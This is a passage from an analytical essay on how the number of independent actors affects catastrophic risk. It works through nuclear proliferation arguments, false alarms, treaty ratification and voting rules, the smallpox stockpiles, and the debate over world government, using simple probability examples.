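For example, suppose that a nuclear state could gain 1 by attacking a country without nuclear weapons, but would lose 20 if any other nuclear state retaliated. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 4.8 per cent. If there are four other nuclear states, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of retaliating, the total chance is 3.9 per cent and the attack is still just worthwhile. A fifth raises the chance to 4.9 per cent, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. A sixth or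 seventh is not needed to deter this attack, but still adds its own risk of an accident.

In a related model, the same two economists argued that some arms races can lead to peace and some disarmament can lead to war. Suppose that each missile fired destroys half an enemy missile on average, and that a country needs 20 surviving missiles to deter an attack. A first strike leaves the victim with 50 missiles if both sides started with 100, but only 10 if both started with 20. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique from 1986, objected that the results depend on questionable assumptions about when a country would attack and what a nuclear war would be like. Waltz would say ten surviving missiles are plenty. If he is wrong, Sagan's small arsenals would be safer against accidents but more tempting to attack.

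Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, later warned against relying on formal models to settle the argument. A model can predict whether more nuclear states make deliberate war more or less likely only if it shows how much each state's probability of starting one changes, not just that each state becomes more cautious. When nine nuclear states become ten, each state's risk must fall by about a tenth to keep the overall risk the same. If every pair of states carries an equal risk of war, the risk per pair must fall by a fifth, because there are 45 pairs instead of 36.

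They thought most models in economics and political science could not make predictions that precise. They also thought accidents and other unintended acts were probably the dominant factor, so their view is closer to Sagan's than a reader might conclude from their 1981 distinction alone.

### Arming the weaker side

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, made the stronger claim that as more countries acquire nuclear weapons, the chance that a conflict between two countries leads to deliberate nuclear war first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every country has them. They assumed that a conflict may become nuclear if only one side has the weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. They supported this with a model of how countries weigh the expected gains and losses of starting a conflict,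 and with historical evidence that they thought fitted it.

The risk rises and then falls because the number of pairs of countries in which only one has nuclear weapons does the same. If n of the world's 195 countries have them, there are n × (195 − n) such pairs. With nine nuclear states, there are 1,674. A tenth would raise the number to 1,850, and it would peak at 9,506 when about half the world's countries had nuclear weapons. If every pair were equally likely to fight, the world would go through a long period of greater danger before it became safer.

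The argument therefore favors selective proliferation. If a nuclear state has one unarmed enemy, giving that enemy nuclear weapons removes the only unequal pair. But if the newly armed country has three unarmed enemies of its own, arming it removes one unequal pair and creates three. The policy would work best where two rivals have no other enemies, but few countries have only one enemy.

The result also depends on zero risk between any two nuclear states. If all 195 countries had nuclear weapons, there would be 18,915 pairs. Suppose only one in a hundred of them was hostile, and each hostile pair had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of at least one such war would be 17 per cent a year, before counting accidents.

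There is also little evidence that pairs of countries are dangerous when only one has nuclear weapons. The only nuclear attacks in history, on Japan in 1945, happened within such a pair, but the United States was then the only nuclear state. Nuclear states have since fought many non-nuclear opponents, including in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine, without using nuclear weapons. Waltz's explanation was that once several countries have nuclear weapons, an attacker cannot be sure how the others will respond, even if its victim has none.

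Acquiring nuclear weapons takes time. Until the weaker of two rival countries has a working arsenal, the stronger one has a reason to strike first, so the weaker country's attempt to match its rival may start the war it was meant to prevent.

### The record of war between nuclear states

Nuclear weapons may make two states that own them more careful and so less likely to fight each other. But they may also make smaller wars more tempting, because neither side expects the fighting to become nuclear. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought a war over the heights near Kargil in Kashmir.

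Trager (2024) reports in a draft statistical paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, that several measures of nuclear stability are associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. He also reports evidence that the result is not explained by reverse causation, in which countries that expect to fight take more care to secure their arsenals.

The finding supports the paradox but does not refute Waltz. It concerns how conflict varies with the stability of nuclear relationships, while his main claim was that nuclear weapons make war less likely. Testing that claim would require comparing India and Pakistan with nuclear weapons to the same two countries without them, and nobody can observe the second case.

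Small wars may also bring back the nuclear danger. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a conventional war that is more likely to turn nuclear by accident the longer it lasts. Conventional forces affect both who is likely to win and how long the fighting lasts. In the model, a country may need larger conventional forces to deter an attack when accidental escalation is possible. Two states can therefore have a low risk of deliberate nuclear war and still face a serious risk of an unintended one.

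Counting all pairs of nuclear states alike can make the historical record look more reassuring than it is. If Israel counts as a nuclear state from 1967, India from 1974 and Pakistan from 1998, there had been about 1,600 pair-years without a nuclear war by 2026. By the 3/n rule, this suggests a risk below 0.2 per cent per pair per year. But most of those years belong to pairs like Britain and France. Only about 260 belong to hostile pairs, counting today's five and the Soviet Union and China up to 1989. For hostile pairs, the same rule gives an upper limit of just over 1 per cent a year.

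### What false alarms can show

Since there has been no nuclear war between nuclear states, researchers have studied the times when one might have started. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, including technical faults, human errors, military exercises and political crises. It maps the ways a war could begin but does not estimate the overall probability.

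If the 60 incidents were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was 45 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it was 6 per cent. The world would probably have avoided nuclear war in either case, so avoiding it does little to show which figure is nearer the truth.

Under the 3/n rule, the number of incidents also does not affect the upper limit on the yearly risk of war. With 60 incidents and no war, the rule allows an average chance of up to 5 per cent per incident. Spread over about 70 years, that is a yearly risk of up to 4.3 per cent. Applying the rule to 70 years without a war gives the same limit without counting any incidents. If historians found 60 more incidents, the limit for each would halve, but there would be twice as many per year, so the yearly limit would stay the same.

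To learn more, researchers have to judge how close each incident came to war. Martin Hellman, who has studied the risk that deterrence fails, contrasts this with checking a cooling pump in a nuclear power plant, which usually either works or doesn't. Crises vary continuously in seriousness, and it is often hard to tell which of two was more dangerous, especially when so much depended on how people behaved. Even so, he thinks an estimate correct only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can be useful, because it would still distinguish an annual risk of one in a hundred from one in a hundred million.

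We can infer little from the known incidents about how much risk a tenth nuclear state would add. Most involve the United States or the Soviet Union, partly because more information about their forces has become public. The United States and Russia also had nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda estimate were ready for launch at short notice in January 2026. A government that stores its warheads separately from its missiles cannot fire them within minutes of a false alarm, so it has more time to discover the mistake.

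### Alerts, allies and new nuclear states

The independent formula assumes that trouble in one country does not change the risk in another, an assumption that fits a nuclear crisis poorly. Suppose two rivals each put their forces on alert on 1 per cent of days for reasons of their own. If these days were independent, both would be on alert on 0.01 per cent of days. If each also went on alert in response to half of the other's alerts, both would be on alert on about 1 per cent of days, a hundred times as often.

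False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack. Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year on average, crises take up 5 per cent of the time, and an alarm has a 2 per cent chance of starting a war in a crisis but only a one in 100,000 chance at other times. The yearly risk of war is then about 0.1 per cent, almost all of it from crises. If forces on alert produce three times as many false alarms, the risk rises to 0.3 per cent.

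Alliances also spread the danger of nuclear war to more states. Waltz described the British and French arsenals partly as a way to ensure that the United States would retaliate for an attack on Europe. The Soviet Union had to consider that a move against Britain or France could bring in American forces. This makes a deliberate attack less attractive, but it also means that an accidental war may involve four nuclear states instead of two.

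A quarrel between two states can also affect others. The Soviet Union said it needed many of its medium-range missiles because of China. The same missiles could reach Western Europe, so some NATO countries concluded that they needed new American missiles there, which then worried the Soviet Union. A third rival can also make a stable balance impossible. Two countries that each want as many warheads as the other can both stop at 100, but if three countries each want as many as the other two combined, they will go from 100 each to 200, then 400. Waltz thought sensible governments would avoid such races because a country needs only enough warheads to deter its enemy, however many the enemy has. But all nine nuclear states were strengthening their arsenals in 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda.

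States' decisions to acquire nuclear weapons are not independent either. In Waltz's account, the Soviet Union followed the United States, China and then India wanted the bomb because their adversaries had it, and he expected Pakistan to follow. If each new nuclear state has a 50 per cent chance of prompting one more, each initial decision adds two states on average, including the first. Going from nine nuclear states to eleven would raise the number of pairs of nuclear states from 36 to 55.

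But such chains often stop. Waltz cites an estimate that more than forty countries could make nuclear weapons by 1980, yet few did. Many felt safe without them or relied on an ally, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits how many states may have them. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan challenges the assumption that governments seek the bomb mainly for military reasons. If a government wants it for prestige or domestic political reasons, a rival's bomb may matter less. Waltz even thought that the prospect of a chain could prevent one, because a country might hesitate to build the bomb if it knew that its rival would follow.

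### Risks that move in opposite directions

Nuclear weapons carry several risks, which can change in different ways as more states acquire them. Suppose a region has five countries that are all hostile to one another, which makes ten pairs. Each pair has a 2 per cent chance of a major conventional war in a given year, or 0.5 per cent if both sides have nuclear weapons. The chance of a deliberate nuclear attack within a pair is 0.5 per cent if only one side has nuclear weapons, and 0.1 per cent if both do. Each nuclear state also has a 0.2 per cent chance of a nuclear accident that kills many people. These numbers are invented, and the table treats the risks as independent.

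| Nuclear states in the region | At least one major conventional war | At least one deliberate nuclear attack | At least one nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The first column follows Waltz, the second Bueno de Mesquita and Riker, and the third Sagan. All three can be right at once. Which risk matters most depends on how many people each kind of disaster would kill, which the number of nuclear states does not show.

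If all five countries have nuclear weapons instead of none, the region can expect 0.15 fewer conventional wars a year and 0.02 more nuclear attacks or accidents. The weapons therefore save lives on average only if a nuclear disaster kills fewer than 7.5 times as many people as a conventional war. If the accident risk is ten times as high, at 2 per cent per country, that limit falls to about 1.4 times. A nuclear attack on a large city could easily exceed either limit, so the optimists' case holds only if nuclear weapons prevent many more wars than in this example, or if attacks and accidents are both much rarer.

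## What international coordination changes

An international agreement can change four things. The first is the number of capable actors, N in the formula for joint risk. If each additional nuclear state adds to the risk, governments can try to keep the number down, and most have agreed by treaty to do so. An agreement can also lower each actor's own risk, p, or change the links between actors. The fourth is the decision rule, which is how many actors must agree before anyone takes a step: any one, a majority, or all.

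### Fewer actors

About 190 states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. It allows only the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to have them. Every other member promises never to acquire any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check its nuclear material.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. If each nuclear state had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of an accident every year, the annual chance of at least one accident would be about 2.5 per cent with 25 states, compared with 0.9 per cent with nine. There would also be 300 pairs of nuclear states instead of 36.

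The treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries that never wanted the bomb gave up little by signing, so members would show more restraint than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq and Libya joined but ran secret weapons programmes, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, a member that wants nuclear weapons must either hide the work from inspectors or leave openly, and both make the attempt slower and riskier. The treaty has probably kept N lower, but most of its members would not have built the bomb even without it.

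### Safer actors

After the smallpox campaign succeeded, the virus survived only in laboratories. In 1978 it infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above one of them in Birmingham, England. Dozens of laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over, and since 1984 only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially kept the virus. The World Health Organization inspects both about every two years.

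This arrangement lowers both the number of laboratories (N) and the yearly risk of an escape from each (p), and the evidence for the first effect is much better. At the rate of 0.2 per cent a year that Klotz and Sylvester used, 50 laboratories would have a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one escape every year, while two would have a 0.4 per cent chance. A laboratory without the virus cannot release it, so the benefit of going from 50 laboratories to two is clear even without a long safety record. It is harder to tell whether the inspections help. The two remaining laboratories have had no known escape in about 84 laboratory-years, but by the 3/n rule that is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 3.6 per cent each.

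Inspectors also see only what governments show them. In 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that the Soviet Union had produced the virus as a weapon in the 1980s, when it officially kept samples only for research.

### Common rules and shared warnings

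When countries adopt the same safety rule, each may become safer, but they all come to depend on the rule being right, as many banks did with the Basel accords. Suppose 195 countries each have an independent 0.1 per cent risk of disaster a year, so the chance of a disaster in at least one of them is 18 per cent. A common rule would cut each country's risk to 0.01 per cent, but has a one-in-twenty chance of containing an unnoticed flaw that would instead raise it to 1 per cent everywhere. With the rule, the chance of at least one disaster falls to about 6 per cent, so the rule is well worth having. But the possible flaw accounts for 70 per cent of the remaining risk, so looking for flaws in the rule would now do more good than making countries follow it more strictly.

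Shared warnings link countries by giving them the same information. The best-developed example is the worldwide monitoring network run by the organisation of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO). The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and the network records waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and samples the air for radioactive material. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations were fully certified by the end of 2025. The network can detect events much fainter than a nuclear explosion. In November 2017, two of its underwater stations picked up a sound from the Argentine submarine San Juan, which had just sunk in the South Atlantic, and the recordings helped narrow the search for the wreck.

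Suppose five governments each rely on their own detectors, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of wrongly concluding that a rival has tested a bomb. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one government makes this mistake in a given year is almost 10 per cent. If they share one network that is no more accurate, the chance is 2 per cent, but all five would believe the mistake. Using four different technologies in the network makes such a mistake less likely, because they are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

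Rivals may keep sharing data even when they agree on little else. Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023. In Chernenko's interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, the head of the treaty's organisation, Robert Floyd, said Russia still operates the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna.

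### Any one, a majority or all

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which any unit can approve a project on its own with those in which a project needs approval at every level. The first accept more good projects and also more bad ones.

The same comparison works for countries. The table applies the model of the unilateralist's curse to five countries, with the same spread of errors as before. The harmful step has a value of −1 and the good step a value of +1. In the last two columns, half of the variance in the countries' errors is shared.

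| Countries that must approve | Harmful step passes, independent errors | Good step passes, independent errors | Harmful step passes, half-shared errors | Good step passes, half-shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 58% | 99.99% | 41% | 98.5% |
| Two | 18% | 99.7% | 21% | 95% |
| Three (a majority) | 3% | 97% | 11% | 89% |
| Four | 0.3% | 82% | 5% | 79% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% | 1.5% | 59% |

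If good and harmful proposals are equally common, a majority vote makes the fewest mistakes. If countries' errors are independent, requiring four of the five votes becomes better once there are more than about five harmful proposals for every good one. Requiring all five becomes better only at about 150 to one, so giving every country a veto makes sense in fields where almost every proposal is harmful. Letting any one country act is best only if good proposals outnumber harmful ones by about 150 to one.

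If all five countries make exactly the same error, the harmful step passes 16 per cent of the time and the good step 84 per cent under every voting rule, because voting cannot correct a mistake that every voter makes.

Adding voters makes majority decisions more accurate but unanimous consent harder to reach. Among 195 countries with independent errors, a majority would almost never reject the good step or approve the bad one, but the good step would have practically no chance of winning everyone's consent.

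Some policies change the decision rule without a vote. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the law professor Ilya Somin suggests that the United States could automatically accept medicines that regulators in other advanced countries have approved. Patients would get good drugs sooner, but if five regulators accepted one another's approvals, any one of them could admit a harmful drug to all five countries. Regulators are much more accurate than the countries in the table, but even a small chance of a wrong approval would rise up to fivefold. The increase would be smaller in practice because regulators study much the same trial data and tend to make the same mistakes.

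### The price of a veto

Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, and India refused to agree. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority was enough (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). It passed by 158 votes to 3.

The second rule was harder to get around. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it. These are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The list was meant to include every country that might be able to build a bomb, so that no member would give up testing while a capable rival stayed free to test.

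Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 required states have not: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. If the 44 states decided independently, each would need a 98.4 per cent chance of ratifying to give a 50 per cent chance that all of them would.

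The nine countries that must still ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can take effect do not decide independently. Russia said it revoked its ratification to match the United States, which had never ratified. Such links can also help the treaty, since US ratification would remove Russia's stated reason for staying out. The treaty may therefore face fewer than nine separate obstacles.

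The veto has also prevented inspections of suspected nuclear tests. Late in 2025, President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of conducting such tests, which both deny. Under the treaty, 30 of the 51 members of an executive council could vote to send inspectors to a suspicious site, and the accused country could not block the decision alone. Floyd told Chernenko that these inspections will be possible only after the treaty takes effect. Until then, experts can only rehearse them, as about 250 people from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in 2026.

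The harm seems smaller when measured in actual tests. More than 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place since 1945, but according to The Korea Times fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. The average fell from about 40 a year before the treaty opened for signature to less than one every two years since. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since then, and none of them has signed. This does not show that the treaty stopped the others, because the Soviet Union and the United States had already paused testing by 1992, and governments that still wanted to test had good reason not to sign.

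A treaty that is easier to bring into force may not bind the countries that matter most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, needed ratification by only 50 states, which could be any states. TRT World's *Treaty banning nuclear arms to enter into force in January* reports that Honduras was the fiftieth to ratify, but that the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia had not signed. The other four nuclear states have not signed either. The treaty therefore has legal force without binding the countries that matter most, while the other treaty has no legal force because those countries can block it.

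Some rules fall between these extremes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed ratification by 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of them. It could not take effect without most of the large consumers, but few countries could have blocked it alone. It came into force within 16 months, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. This kind of threshold works when the harm depends on the combined total from all countries. A test ban is harder to design this way, because a single new test may lead other countries to test too.

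### Whether large groups can bind themselves

A treaty binds only the countries that agree to it. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) tested how a group's size affects whether its members accept a binding rule. They put 308 students into groups of 4, 8 or 12, which stayed together for 20 rounds.

Each student received 10 points a round and could put them into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 2.4 and divided equally among the whole group. In each round, students first said whether they were willing to commit to contributing everything. Those who were willing saw how many others had said the same, then voted on whether to make the commitment binding. A single vote against stopped it. If it passed, it bound only the willing students, and each of them paid 1 point for it.

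If everyone joined, each student earned 23 points, compared with 10 if nobody contributed. But if three students in a group of four joined and the fourth contributed nothing, the three earned 17 each and the fourth earned 28. The experimenters scaled the payments so that the same share of students joining produced the same earnings in groups of any size. Students who cared only about money would therefore have had no reason to behave differently in larger groups.

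| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a binding commitment formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposals that everyone was willing to join | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Votes passed when most (at least three quarters) but not all were willing | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Groups with a member who always voted no in such cases | 42% | 77% | 90% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

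About one student in five always voted no when most but not all of the group was willing to join. This share did not differ detectably between small and large groups, but larger groups were more likely to contain at least one such student. If each student had an independent 20 per cent chance of always voting this way, 59 per cent of groups of 4 would contain at least one, as would 83 per cent of groups of 8 and 93 per cent of groups of 12. These percentages are not far from the measured figures.

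These students almost always voted yes when everyone was willing to join, so they apparently objected to free riders rather than to the commitment itself. Yet blocking the commitment seldom brought the free riders in. After such a failure, a student who had stayed out joined in the next round 45 per cent of the time in groups of four and 28 per cent in the larger groups.

A majority vote would stop one person from blocking the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, Detemple and Kosfeld point out that many groups have no authority to enforce a majority's decision on those who reject it. States are in this position, since they can usually refuse to join a treaty that others have voted for.

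Most large treaties have tools that the students lacked. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the banned chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and a fund helps poorer members pay for substitutes. Diplomats can also talk to each other and rewrite a proposal that has failed. The experiment shows that a group's size alone can prevent an agreement that would benefit everyone, but the Montreal Protocol shows that trade rules and payments can overcome this.

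### The case against a world government

A world government could settle questions by majority and enforce the result. In IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, James Hughes calls for much stronger institutions above states, though not for a world government. He wants them to act as a kind of "global forebrain" to foresee and respond to dangers. He thinks people notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm of having no government.

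Robin Hanson, who complains that governments already act too much alike, fears that a world government would eventually destroy civilisation. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who will die in any month when that mood is suicidal. To live for 83 years, this person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A world government would likewise have to avoid every disastrous mood or misjudgement for as long as it lasted. If there are many powers and one destroys itself, others can take its place.

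Suppose a world government has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of making a decision that ends civilisation. Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one such decision is 63 per cent. If there are nine separate powers, each with the same independent risk of ruining only itself, the chance that all nine do so in the same year is negligible. But if any one of them could ruin everybody, the chance of disaster over the thousand years is 99.99 per cent. Hanson's comparison therefore favours separate powers only if the damage stays with the power that fails. He accepts that some powers could be large enough to destroy civilisation if they failed, and one Overcoming Bias reader suggests this is a reason to have fewer of them, perhaps under a world government.

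Another reader replies that governments have safeguards against sudden moods. In the United States, for example, a mood would have to last for years before its supporters controlled Congress. If three bodies must all consent to a step, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of falling into a disastrous mood in a given year, all three will do so in the same year about once in a million years. If the same mood sweeps through the whole society, that happens about once in a hundred years. The same reasoning applies to separate countries, which is a problem for Hanson's view. If elites everywhere already form a single consensus, as he believes, 195 governments offer much less protection against a disastrous mood than 195 independent ones would.

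In Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson raises a different danger, that a stable and restrictive world government might stop people from ever settling other stars. He considers this the largest remaining obstacle to civilisation becoming visible across the galaxy. A reader objects that, by Hanson's own estimate, new civilisations could arise on Earth for another half a billion years, so the government would have to keep control for all that time. Hanson thinks today's forms of government are too inept to run the world for long, so in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* he worries more about a better-run world government with bad aims.

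Somin's objections concern more immediate dangers. A world government would have no rivals to learn from or compete with, and voters, who already know little about their own country's policies, would have to judge policies for the whole planet. People who suffered under it would have nowhere to go. Today people can at least try to leave their country, though fewer than one in 25 live outside the country where they were born. Somin admits that a world government might make it easier to move between regions, but he doesn't trust it to do so.

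His greatest fear is a global dictatorship. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming one in any year and says that this adds up to 37 per cent over a century. That is actually the chance that it stays democratic throughout. The chance that it becomes a dictatorship is 63 per cent, so he understates his own case.

How long a dictatorship would last matters even more. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states are at their weakest when power passes to new leaders. If they have free neighbours, they must let future leaders learn about the outside world or risk falling behind, and what those leaders learn may make them lose faith in the system. Totalitarian states without free neighbours don't face this problem.

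Suppose any democracy has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship with free neighbours has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, about 17 per cent of separate countries are dictatorships at any time. If the world as a whole has the same 1 per cent risk, but a worldwide dictatorship has only a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, the world spends about 91 per cent of the time under one. These rates are invented. The result depends mainly on how much harder it is to end a dictatorship without outside help, and there has never been a worldwide dictatorship from which to measure that.

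Somin also argues that a world government is unnecessary because a few large powers can solve most problems by agreement. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse gas emissions, and each knows that the deal would probably collapse if it cheated. Such an agreement works for climate change but does much less against a danger that can start anywhere. If each of 195 countries has a 0.01 per cent chance a year of starting a pandemic, and five of them reduce theirs to zero, the annual chance that at least one country starts a pandemic falls only from 1.93 to 1.88 per cent.

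His point about nuclear weapons is stronger. A world government with the only nuclear arsenal would remove the risk of war between nuclear states, including war started by a false alarm. But nobody could deter that government from using the weapons on its own people, so it would create a risk of tyranny that might not end.

### Varied policies as experiments and insurance

A world government would take away the chance to compare different policies. Suppose nobody knows how good any of ten policies is, and their true values follow a standard normal distribution. If the world picks one at random, the expected value is zero. If ten countries each try a different one and everyone then adopts the best, the expected value is about 1.5.

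A policy's results depend partly on luck, so the policy that looks best has usually been lucky. If luck varies as much as the true values do, the expected value of the apparent winner falls to about 1.1. That is still far better than choosing without a trial, but the world benefits only if governments look at the results and are willing to change course.

Variety also provides insurance, even if nobody learns anything from it. Suppose each of ten banking rules has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a crisis. If every country uses the same rule, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all have a crisis. If countries are divided equally among the ten rules, a tenth of them still have a crisis on average, but the chance that they all do is one in ten billion. Countries whose banks survive can then lend to the others.

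If a crisis in any country would bring down banks everywhere, the same variety of rules would do harm. The chance that at least one of the ten rules fails is 65 per cent, so the world would be much safer with a single rule, provided it was no worse than the others. If governments do not know which of these situations they are in, they can keep different rules but limit lending between their countries' banks. This keeps the harm within borders and preserves the value of the experiment.

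### Which decisions to share

Whether countries should decide together or separately depends on where the harm from a mistake falls and where the benefit from a success falls.

| Harm from a mistake | Benefit from a success | Example | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Local | Tax rates | Each country decides |
| Local | Global | A vaccine trial with willing volunteers | Each country decides, others help pay |
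| Global | Local | Keeping a dangerous virus in a national laboratory | Strict common limits, with inspection |
| Global | Global | Cooling the planet | A joint vote that no single country can block |

Hanson and Somin are right about the first two rows. A bad tax mainly hurts the country that adopts it, and others can learn from the mistake. In a best-shot case, where the benefit is global, giving other countries a veto would be even worse. Best-shot efforts often lack money, which other countries can supply.

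Advocates of joint decisions are right about the other two rows. In the third row, a veto does the world little harm, because if other countries wrongly refuse, only one country loses a benefit. Strict rules therefore suit the smallpox virus better than they would a vaccine. In the fourth row, a wrong refusal may do as much harm as a wrong approval, so requiring everyone's consent is a poor rule unless nearly all proposals are harmful.

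Countries can't always tell in advance whether any harm from a new technology will stay local or spread. Supporters of the technology tend to expect harm to stay local, while opponents expect it to spread, so countries may disagree about who should decide before they disagree about the technology itself. Letting the country that wants to act settle who decides would bring back the unilateralist's curse.

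None of these arrangements requires a world government. The World Health Organization can inspect two smallpox laboratories without any power to set taxes or command an army. A body that deals with a single danger can still make a mistake that affects every country, but governments can refuse to cooperate with it or replace it, and they would still have their own courts, armies and elections. Most of what Somin and Caplan fear comes from giving one body all these powers.
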